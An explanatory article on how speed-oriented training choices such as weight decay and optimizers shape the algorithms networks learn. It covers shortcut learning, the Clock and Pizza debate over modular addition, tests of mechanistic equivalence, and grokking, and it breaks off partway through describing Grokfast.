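# How training choices made for speed change the algorithm a neural network learns

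## Same score, different computation: the background and the argument

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called weights. Developers choose a training procedure that sets these weights, instead of writing the rule for turning inputs into outputs themselves. Many of their choices about the procedure are meant to help the network reach a good score sooner. Researchers have asked whether such choices also change how the trained network computes its answers, even when its score stays the same.

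### Training a network

The usual teaching example is a network that reads handwritten digits. 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* works through a version whose input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 brightness values. Each unit, or neuron, in the next layer multiplies these values by its weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to get its activation. The network has two such layers of 16 neurons each, followed by ten output neurons, one for each digit. The output neuron with the highest activation gives the network's answer. The network has 13,002 weights and biases in total.

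Training starts from random weights, which produce random answers. A loss function measures how bad the answers are. For each image, it adds up the squared differences between the ten outputs and their correct values, and the loss is the average of these sums over all the training images. The gradient of the loss is a list of 13,002 numbers, one for each weight or bias, which together give the direction in which the loss rises most steeply. The training program moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction by adding −η∇L to them, where ∇L is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. It then computes the gradient again and repeats. In practice, the program estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

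This procedure only moves downhill from its starting point. A loss function with thousands of inputs has many valleys, and the starting point affects which one the weights end up in. Two equally deep valleys can contain quite different weights.

A low loss on the training images shows only that the network fits examples it has already seen, so developers hold some data back. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (2024), which includes a primer on these methods, gives a typical split of 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Developers use the validation set to tune settings and pick the best version of the network, and the test set to get the score they report. The primer compares the validation set to a mock exam and the test set to the real one. Normally all three sets come from a random split of one collection, so the test images are similar in kind to the training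 images.

### Three choices in the recipe

A training recipe is everything a developer chooses about how a network trains, including the data and the loss. The parts that matter most here are the regularizer, the data augmentation and the optimizer.

A regularizer is a term or procedure that favours some weight settings over others that fit the data as well. The standard example is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step. With weight decay of strength λ, the SGD update becomes

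w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η ∂L/∂w

so each weight shrinks by a small fraction before the usual step. The textbook chapter *Weight Decay* illustrates the effect with two thermometers side by side. A model multiplies each reading by a weight and adds the results. The weights (1, 1) and (501, −499) both sum to 2, so as long as the thermometers agree, the two models give the same output: if both read 20.0 degrees, either model gives 40. If the first thermometer reads 20.1 instead, the model that adds the two readings gives 40.1, and the model that in effect subtracts them gives 90.1. Training without a regularizer can settle on the second model, because in a small sample the tiny differences between the thermometers may happen to match the noise in the data. Weight decay makes that very unlikely. Its penalty grows with the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for the first model and 500,002 for the second.

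Augmentation means adding altered or derived copies of the training examples. For photographs, *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) lists random crops and horizontal flips as typical. A flipped photograph of a horse still shows a horse, so it provides a second example with almost no extra work. But flipping a "b" turns it into a "d", so choosing an augmentation takes some knowledge of the task.

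The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Plain SGD multiplies the gradient by the learning rate. Adam uses a running record of past gradients to scale the step separately for each weight. Newer rules such as Muon work on a whole matrix of weights at once.

Developers usually judge all three by the network's final score on held-out data and by how quickly it gets there. Both numbers are easy to compare, and long training runs are expensive. AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, formalizes this comparison. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as having nine tasks, including speech recognition and translation, and timing how long each algorithm takes on fixed hardware to reach a preset validation score. For one of the image classifiers, the target is an error rate of about 22.6%. Two algorithms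 that reached every target in the same time would tie, regardless of what their networks compute internally.

Individual developers reason similarly. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) compared two optimizers for an image generator, AdamW (Adam with a separate weight-decay step) and a hybrid of Muon and AdamW. The hybrid reached a training loss of 0.41 in 257,000 steps, while AdamW needed 385,000. The developers cite this lasting advantage as their reason for using the hybrid throughout pretraining. The hybrid is therefore a speed intervention, meaning a change to the training recipe that developers adopt because the network reaches a target score in fewer steps or less time.

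In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trace the emphasis on speed to a picture the field took from convex optimization, where the loss is shaped like a single bowl. Every sound method reaches the bottom, so the only thing to compare is how long each takes. Neural networks do not have such a loss, and early critics expected training to get stuck in bad valleys. Large networks turned out to reach good solutions anyway, so researchers had little reason to give up the picture, even though those solutions can differ from one another.

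### Behavioural equivalence

Two networks are behaviourally equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. People often use the term more loosely for two networks that get the same score. This looser sense is much weaker, because two classifiers that are each 98% accurate can make their mistakes on different images and so disagree on up to 4% of the images.

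In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained 20 pairs of small networks on handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 first and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then had the same further training on all ten digits. In 16 of the pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but they still gave different answers on about 3% of the test images.

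In either sense, the equivalence holds only for the inputs in question. Suppose every cow in a collection of photos stands on grass, and grass never appears without a cow. One classifier outputs "cow" when it detects the animal, and another does so when it detects the grass. They agree on every photo in the collection and would agree on any number of new photos of the same kind, but they would disagree on a photo of a cow at the beach.

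Something close to this happens with real systems. Beery, Van Horn and Perona ran such a test in 2018, and *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) reproduces some of the results. The image recognition system ranked "cow" first, with a confidence of 0.99, for a cow in an alpine pasture. For two photos of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

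Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term shortcut for a rule that, like the grass rule, does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Their toy example uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these pictures correctly, using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position. Testing a network on more pictures of the same kind cannot show which of these rules it uses. A standard fully connected network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have learned this shortcut. The training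 data therefore allowed several rules, and the choice of architecture helped determine which one the network learned.

A model can also score well above chance by using shortcuts. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) cites a model whose only input was eight background pixels from each image in PlantVillage, a collection of plant photographs. The model reached 49% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for random guessing.

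### Looking inside the network

Without a beach photo, a researcher has to look inside the network to tell whether it uses the animal rule or the grass rule. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use a network's weights and activations to work out what it computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires such an analysis to examine the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. With the cow classifier, a researcher might look for an internal signal that rises and falls with the amount of grass, suppress it, and see whether the answer "cow" disappears. Finding the signal would not be enough, because a network can carry information that plays no part in its answer. The work also requires access to the activations, which outsiders often lack.

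Many of the clearest results of this kind come from small networks that show grokking, a long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing to unseen data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*, where they trained a network on division modulo 97. The network got almost all the training problems right in under 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the held-out problems.

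These tasks suit the question about speed because they run on a single graphics processor, their correct answers follow a known mathematical rule, and the delay is long enough that a speed intervention can shorten it greatly. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) cites one method that shortens the delay more than fiftyfold.

### The argument in five steps

The argument for considering the training recipe when interpreting a network has five steps. The first four are claims that experiments could refute, and the fifth is a practical recommendation that depends on them.

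1. Several mechanisms can produce the same measured behaviour. "Mechanism" here means the way a network produces its output, at whatever level of detail. Beyond the toy case of stars and moons, *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks with the same task and the same loss function ended up with different internal structures, depending on their starting weights. There is evidence on the other side too. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) points out that trained networks "don't just learn any-old solution" and often match recordings from brains, which suggests that the task and the architecture narrow the field considerably. The claim needs only two live candidates, but how often a realistic task leaves that many open is uncertain.

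2. The recipe influences which mechanism a network learns. Since the starting weights can make a difference by themselves, a fair test keeps them fixed and varies the recipe. Pascanu and colleagues did this with three optimizers, SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, on a small network that learned three scrambled versions of the digit task one after another. With Shampoo, the network's activations varied along fewer dimensions, and it forgot less of the earlier tasks. This is a real internal difference with a visible effect on behaviour, though it falls short of showing that the networks solve the task by different mechanisms.

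3. Changes that developers make for speed are among those that have this influence. Shampoo is a case in point, because a distributed version of it won one of the two tracks in the first AlgoPerf competition, which ranked algorithms by speed. But a faster optimizer need not lead anywhere new. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compares plain gradient descent with a variant called scalar-Adam and finds that they reach similar solutions at very different rates. At matched training loss, the distance between the two solutions shrank by a factor of more than 30 as the learning rate came down. The claim therefore has to be tested for each intervention separately.

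4. The usual scores do not show the difference. A test set from the same source as the training set cannot separate the cow from the grass. Mutlu's digit networks make the point with an internal measure, a similarity score for activations on which 0 means perfect agreement. The pairs with matching accuracy averaged 0.139, and in a longer run with five pairs the figure was 0.190 after 50,000 steps of shared training. Yet when Mutlu froze the networks and trained new output layers on their activations, with 500 labelled examples per digit, the two histories did practically equally well. Activations can evidently look different and still hold much the same usable information, so an internal measure can overstate a difference just as a score can hide one.

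5. So a finding about a network trained with one recipe needs a fresh check before anyone applies it to a network trained with another. This bears directly on auditing, where people may want to use what they learned from one model to judge the next. The recommendation is about the burden of proof, and it is compatible with most findings carrying over intact. It may also be too modest: the study of rhythm switching warns that an analysis of a single training run can lead to overly specific conclusions about how a network works, and in that study a different random start was enough to change the structure.

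## When do two networks run different algorithms? The case of modular addition

Every step of that argument depends on being able to tell whether two networks work the same way. Networks can differ at four levels, and researchers disagree partly because they compare them at different levels.

The outermost level is the input-output function, which is the output the network gives for each input. The next level is the algorithm, the sequence of intermediate quantities the network computes between input and output. A person can add 38 and 47 by way of 70 and 15 (adding the tens, then the ones) or by way of 88 (adding 50, then subtracting 3). Both routes end at 85, so you can only tell them apart by looking at the intermediate numbers. The third level is the circuit, the particular set of neurons, attention heads and weights that carries out an algorithm in one network. Two networks can therefore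 run the same algorithm on different circuits. The last level is the encoding, which is how widely a network spreads a computation over its neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) found that the same algorithm occupied the equivalent of about 154 neurons in a layer of 256 after one training procedure and about 254 after another.

Modular addition is a good test case for these distinctions. The task is to add two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and give the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 12 this is clock arithmetic, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. With p = 59 there are only 3,481 pairs, so a researcher can check them all. Two networks that get every pair right give the same answer for every possible input, so any difference between them must be in how they compute those answers.

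Most of the networks in this section are small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each number has an embedding, a list of adjustable values that represents it. An attention step combines the embeddings of a and b, using weights it calculates from the embeddings. A layer of neurons then processes the result. Each neuron applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. The last step gives each candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and the candidate with the highest logit is the network's answer.

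### The Clock

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a transformer that had grokked modular addition. The network trained on only 30% of the pairs and learned to answer the other 70% perfectly, according to *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which builds on that network. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues gave the name "Clock" to the method that Nanda's group had described.

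The method places the numbers on a circle. Pick a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The number a then sits at the angle wa, with coordinates (cos wa, sin wa). To add two angles, the network multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b:

cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb = cos w(a+b)

sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb = sin w(a+b)

It then compares the result with the position of each candidate c:

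logit(c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc = cos w(a+b−c)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b, plus or minus a multiple of p. On an ordinary clock face, k is 1 and w is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. These angles add up to 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, the position of 1. So the logit for 1 is 1, and the logits for its neighbours 0 and 2 are 0.87.

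With p = 59 the runner-up would score 0.994, only slightly below the correct answer. Trained networks therefore use several frequencies and add up the logits. A wrong answer that scores nearly as high as the correct one at one frequency usually scores much lower at another.

The Clock has to multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b. Attention can do this, and adding embeddings cannot, because attention multiplies one quantity by a weight that it has calculated from another.

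### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues removed that multiplication by replacing the learned attention weights with constants, so that the attention step could only add the two embeddings with fixed weights. The network still learned the task.

Averaging the positions of a and b gives the midpoint between them, which lies inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The second factor points in the direction of half the summed angle. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The points closer to that line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices, which explains the name Pizza. The network still has to turn half the angle into the whole angle, and absolute values are enough for that, because |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than about 0.17 away from cos 2t. Applied to the midpoint, this gives approximately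 |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b). Doing the same with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The comparison with each candidate then works as in the Clock, and the result is

logit(c) = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

The only difference from the Clock's formula is the factor in front, which depends on how far apart a and b are.

A real layer of ReLU neurons uses more than two terms to double the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had confirmed this step by listing the layer's outputs for all possible inputs, and explains the step as a form of numerical integration. In an idealized version, the midpoint lies at distance r from the centre and at angle t, and a neuron with phase φ outputs ReLU(r cos(t−φ)). Multiplying each output by cos 2φ and summing over neurons with phases evenly spaced around the circle approximates an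 integral whose exact value is ⅔ r cos 2t, and more neurons make the approximation closer. Zhong and colleagues traced the weights of one simplified network and found 44 neurons serving a single circle. The weighted sum of these neurons' outputs closely followed a cosine of twice the angle.

The clock face shows how the extra factor shrinks the logits. The number 10 has coordinates (0.50, −0.87) and 3 has (0, 1). Their midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which is 0.26 from the centre at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees and the right answer, 1, but every logit is only about a quarter as large as in the Clock. The numbers 10 and 4 are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and every logit is zero. The numbers 11 and 5 have the same midpoint, so the midpoint is not enough to distinguish 10 + 4, which is 2, from 11 + 5, which is 4.

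| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Difference a − b | Clock logit for the right answer | Pizza logit for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 10 = 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 + 8 = 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza algorithm therefore needs several frequencies, because at each one the Pizza factor is close to zero for some pairs of inputs. One of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained with p = 59 used frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 10, the factor is only 0.03 at frequency 3 but 0.93 at frequency 17. With a modulus of 12, other frequencies can't always compensate in this way. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the circle at every odd frequency, which makes the factor zero, and at even frequencies the formula gives the answers 2 and 8 the same score. A prime modulus such as 59 avoids this problem because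 no two numbers are exactly opposite.

### Evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with constant attention to a standard one with learned attention. Both learned addition modulo 59 and arranged the numbers in circles, but they differed on two measures.

Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b, averaged over a sample of inputs and candidate answers. If a network begins by adding the embeddings, a small change to either one has the same effect on the logits, but if it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for the network with constant attention and 33.36% for the standard one.

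Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on a − b. This logit depends on a − b in the Pizza formula but not in the Clock formula. The metric is the standard deviation of the correct logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and then divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference between a and b accounts for almost all the variation. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.

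They also deleted all but one circle from the networks' embeddings. The network with constant attention then got 32.8% of the pairs right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza factor predicts. With three circles it got 91.4% right. The standard network's accuracy did not vary with a − b, and three circles were enough for 100%. For the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from a single circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. A good fit to one formula alone would prove little, because the two overlap so much. When Sager and colleagues generated artificial Pizza logits, waves of the Clock's form still explained 81% of their variance.

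To find where one algorithm replaces the other, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate that runs from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (fully learned attention) and trained many networks at rates across that range. Low rates produced Pizzas and high rates produced Clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary. The boundary was at a higher attention rate in wider networks. The researchers attribute this to extra width making the ordinary layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number. Networks near the boundary may be hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

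These results cover only a minority of the networks that learned the task. Of the successful one-layer transformers, 34% had circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left the study of their algorithms for later work.

In these experiments, the researchers varied the attention rate, the width, the number of layers and the random starting weights, but did not compare regularizers or optimizers. In the main experiments, they trained every network on 80% of the pairs, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 2. The paper therefore supports the first step of the argument, that several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, much more than the third, that changes made for speed select between them. Two results hint that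 architecture alone does not determine which algorithm a network learns. After several tries, the researchers got a clear Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156, from a very wide network with normal attention. In one standard network, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded, so when training stops might matter too.

Sager and colleagues computed distance irrelevance for networks trained with Adam and eight other optimizers, including Muon and Shampoo. Every value was above 0.97, so none of the networks was a Pizza. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the optimizer can switch a network from one algorithm to the other, because their networks received a and b side by side, as two separate blocks of input, instead of adding their embeddings. Zhong and colleagues had already found that one-layer networks with side-by-side inputs tend to have very high distance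 irrelevance, so the Pizza may not have been a realistic option with any optimizer. A fairer test would vary the optimizer in a network that adds its embeddings and is close to the boundary between the two algorithms.

### The case for a single algorithm

Two later papers from an overlapping group of researchers dispute that there are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

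By the exact theorem, a number's remainders modulo several factors determine the number, provided that the factors have no common divisors. For example, if a number below 91 (7 × 13) leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers with the same remainder, and the answer is where the cosets overlap.

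A prime modulus has no factors other than 1 and itself, but a network can still do something similar. Consider a neuron whose response to a number is a wave of frequency 11. Modulo 66, the wave has the same height at every multiple of 6, so the neuron picks out a coset. Modulo 67, each step of 6 shifts the wave by about 5 degrees, so the neuron responds almost as strongly to 6 as to 0, and slightly less with each further step. McCracken and colleagues call the set of numbers that get a strong response an approximate coset. Neurons of different frequencies narrow the answer down to different approximate cosets, and the right answer is where these overlap most.

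They prove that the number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 59, their formula implies that with four randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer has at least a 50% chance of beating every other answer by more than a tenth of the highest possible score. They trained networks with one to four layers, including both of Zhong and colleagues' attention types. Over a wide range of training settings, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves and keep the accuracy at 100%. With a modulus of 66, all the architectures favoured frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

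This is good evidence of a shared strategy, but at a coarser level than the one Zhong and colleagues described. McCracken and colleagues call this strategy an "abstract algorithm" and compare it to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of links that programmers can implement in several ways. They accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features it uses. Their theorem models the output as a sum of terms cos w(a+b−c), without the Pizza factor, so the difference between the Clock and the Pizza cannot show up in it.

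Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a stronger claim about the intermediate quantities themselves. Their starting point is an earlier finding that neurons in the first layer after the embeddings or attention are "simple". Before the ReLU, such a neuron has the value

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

where the phases φ₁ and φ₂ set where the two waves peak. If the phases are equal, this expands to

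(cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ

The inputs now enter only through the two sums in brackets, which are the coordinates of the two embeddings added together, or twice their midpoint. However many neurons share the frequency, their combined activity has only two dimensions, and its values fill a disc, which is the Pizza's set of midpoints. If the two phases are independent of each other, the four quantities cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb all remain. They describe one circle for each input, and the two circles together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates of a to those of b flattens this torus into the disc. The Clock would require a single circle at this point, with coordinates cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b), and neither case produces one.

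Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then downloaded the Pizza and Clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. For one frequency in each network, they measured how many dimensions the first-layer activity occupied. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the activity formed the same disc. In a network with side-by-side inputs, the variance was spread about equally over four dimensions, as it is for a torus.

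They also trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most strongly. A neuron with equal phases responds most strongly to a pair with a = b, and the neurons clustered around such pairs whether attention was constant or learned. A statistical distance between the distributions for constant and learned attention was 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.17 to 0.21 between either of them and the distribution for networks with side-by-side inputs. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

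### What is left of the difference

The two kinds of network give identical answers but different logits, and distance irrelevance measures this difference. It uses only the network's outputs, so it describes the input-output function in fine detail. Gradient symmetricity measures how the outputs respond to changes in the embeddings. Neither measure uses the activity of the hidden layer, where the disc is, so the two sets of findings can both be correct.

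Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have answered the two papers in print. The closest thing to a reply is in an appendix to their original paper, where they say they treat the output pattern, "rather than the actual computation circuits", as the defining feature of the Pizza. By that definition, a network could have a disc in its first layer and not be a Pizza, if later steps remove most of the dependence on a − b. Their critics classify networks by the shape of the first-layer activity, so the two groups can put the same network in different classes.

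If an algorithm is defined by its intermediate quantities, the critics have the stronger case about the first layer, because even the network that served as the Clock's main example lacks the clean product the Clock requires. But the networks still differ somewhat. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some neurons in networks with learned attention carry an extra term that depends directly on a + b, and they describe attention as a weak non-linear step. When they applied the two older measures to their own networks, the distance between the two attention types was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity. They label the second figure a very strong difference in their table, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the two groups are very close under all metrics.

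The single-circle experiment is also hard to explain if the standard network uses only midpoints. Nearly opposite numbers have midpoints close to the centre, where different answers almost overlap, yet the standard network's accuracy did not suffer there. The last 1% of the variance may matter most in exactly those cases. Most likely, the standard network works largely like a Pizza and attention adds a partial correction of the kind the Clock would provide, which would make the difference between the two networks one of degree.

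The training recipe complicates the claim that the Clock does not occur in practice, because the hundreds of newly trained networks used a different recipe from the original, and only the two downloaded networks used the original one. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained with Adam in small batches on 90% of the pairs, with very light weight decay, and used different learning rates and weight decay for the two attention types. Zhong and colleagues had used AdamW with a much larger weight decay setting and all the training pairs at once. McCracken and colleagues tried several learning rates and twelve weight decay values, and the first-layer neurons remained simple throughout, which makes it less likely that the recipe explains the result.

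The networks' circuits clearly differ. Learned attention contributes to the computation in only one of them, and the frequencies vary between networks. In the two released networks, the discs that the critics examined had frequencies 17 and 21.

Researchers still speak of two algorithms. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* describes the standard transformer as using the Clock, and Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, cites the Pizza as proof that the task has more than one algorithmic solution. But Nguyen also shows that an apparent difference between algorithms can come from the order in which the numbers are listed. Earlier work had found that transformers trained to multiply modulo a prime used all frequencies, whereas those trained to add used only a few, which suggested a different algorithm. However, every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number,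 and multiplying two of these powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When Nguyen listed the numbers by exponent, the dense pattern of frequencies disappeared.

### A formal test

Whether two networks share an algorithm thus depends partly on how much detail the description keeps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines an interpretation as an account of a network at a chosen level of detail. The account consists of variables and a rule for calculating each one from earlier ones. It must simplify the network's circuit while reproducing its output to within a stated error. Any network that fits the account is an implementation of it, and two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

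This definition leads to a test that does not require anyone to know what the interpretations are. Sun and Toneva call it Congruity. Suppose a researcher wants to compare networks 1 and 2. The researcher first makes a variant of network 1 by altering components that play no part in the task, so the variant must share network 1's interpretation. The next step is to compare activations, by measuring how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's and back again. Network 1 will be closer either to its own variant or to network 2. The researcher repeats the comparison with many variants, and also with the roles of the two networks reversed. If s is the number of times that the variant is closer in n rounds of two comparisons, the score is

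1 − |s/n − 1|

If the networks share an interpretation, network 2 is another implementation of it, so the variant should be closer about half the time. This gives a score near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

To check the method on a task with known answers, the researchers wrote six procedures by hand for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four were based on sorting and two on counting. They built each procedure into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each. Networks with the same procedure scored high. Different sorting procedures scored 0.43 against one another on average, and sorting against counting scored 0.01, so the score also reflects how closely two procedures are related. A practical drawback of the method is that someone must first work out which components play no part in the task.

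Sun and Toneva also prove upper and lower bounds relating the distance between two interpretations to the similarity of the networks' activations. The upper bound grows with how far apart the implementations of a single interpretation can be, which they call compression. At one extreme, an interpretation that specifies the entire circuit has only one implementation, so any change to the circuit's weights counts as a new interpretation. At the other, an interpretation that specifies only the input and output fits every network that gives those outputs. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem lies between these extremes, with the Clock and the Pizza closer to the detailed end.

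Modular addition was not among their test cases, but it shows how much a linear comparison can depend on such choices. A linear map can flatten a torus into a disc but cannot reverse the change. The comparison would therefore separate networks that add their embeddings from networks with side-by-side inputs, although McCracken and colleagues assign both to one abstract algorithm. It would also show little similarity between a disc of frequency 17 and a disc of frequency 21, because no linear map turns one wave into the other. Two networks could then fail the test only because their random starting weights led them to different frequencies. McCracken and colleagues avoid this by relabelling the numbers separately for each group of neurons, so that every frequency becomes 1 and the two discs match.

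## Regularizers and other ways to speed up grokking: what changes inside and what stays

The Clock and the Pizza both work for pairs of numbers the network has never seen. A network can also memorize the modular addition answers for its training pairs, but then it has no rule for other pairs. During grokking, the network's algorithm changes from memorization to a general method while its accuracy on the training pairs stays at 100%. Whether and when this happens depends heavily on the regularizer.

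### How weight decay removes the memorized answers

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) tracked this change inside a one-layer transformer for addition modulo 113, the same network in which they had found the Clock. They trained it with AdamW and a weight decay of 1. The network soon got all the training pairs right, but it took around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to do well on the other pairs.

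The researchers had found that the finished network relied on five frequencies, so they could measure in two ways how much earlier versions of it relied on the same five. Restricted loss is the loss when only these frequencies are kept in the logits, and it falls when the general method begins to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only these frequencies are removed. Removing a few frequencies barely harms a network that has memorized its answers, so excluded loss rises only when the network starts to depend on the general method.

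For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training data. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the general circuit formed, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the weights shrank sharply and the test loss suddenly dropped. Test performance therefore jumped after the general circuit had formed, as the network lost its remaining memorized answers. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the general circuit did not form.

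Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a reason for this. Training minimizes a total loss with two parts:

L = cross-entropy + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

Cross-entropy falls as the logit of the correct answer rises above the others, so larger logits reduce it even when every training answer is already right. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore tends to increase the weight norm ‖θ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, while weight decay, with strength α, reduces it. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces larger logits with the same weight norm.

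Suppose a memorizing circuit needs a norm of 30 to produce certain logits on the training pairs, and a general circuit needs a norm of only 20 to produce the same logits. The cross-entropy is the same for both, but the penalty is 450α for the memorizing circuit and 200α for the general one. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorizing one, even when training accuracy can't rise any further.

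Efficiency explains which circuit the network ends up using, but the delay also requires the general circuit to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this with a simulation in which two fixed lookup tables stood in for the two circuits, and training adjusted only how strongly each table contributed to the logits. Each strength was the product of two numbers, w = w₁w₂. The gradient for w₁ is proportional to w₂, so a small starting value of w₂ makes a circuit slow to learn. When the general circuit was more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation grokked, and that circuit began to grow noticeably around step 2,500. The test loss never fell when the general circuit was less efficient than the memorizing one, and it fell immediately when both circuits learned at the same speed.

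The amount of data matters too. A memorizing circuit has to store every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a general circuit already covers the new examples. There should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorizing if they continued training it on a much smaller dataset, and it did. They call this ungrokking. Near the critical size, a network improved late but only partially, reaching a test accuracy of 83%.

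The experiments by Nanda and colleagues fit this account. With a modulus of 53, there are few pairs to memorize, and networks generalized with a weight decay of 5 but never with a weight decay of 1. With a modulus of 113, networks generalized without any delay when the training set contained at least 60% of the pairs instead of 30%.

### Ways to shorten the delay

The simplest way to speed up grokking is to increase weight decay. Nanda and colleagues tried values of 0.3, 1 and 3, and the average time to grok fell from about 20,000 epochs to about 3,000 as weight decay increased.

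Other regularizers affect grokking differently from weight decay. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. When Nanda and colleagues used it in place of weight decay on this task, networks still grokked at dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5, but seemed to take much longer. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values never led to grokking. The researchers suspect that this penalty leaves too few neurons active for the general method, which uses many.

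Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, changed the gradient instead. Memorizing happens quickly and generalizing slowly, so they reasoned that the slowly changing part of the gradient is what leads to generalization. Their method averages the gradients from the last w steps and adds a multiple of that average to the current gradient g:

ĝ = g + λ · (average of the last w gradients)

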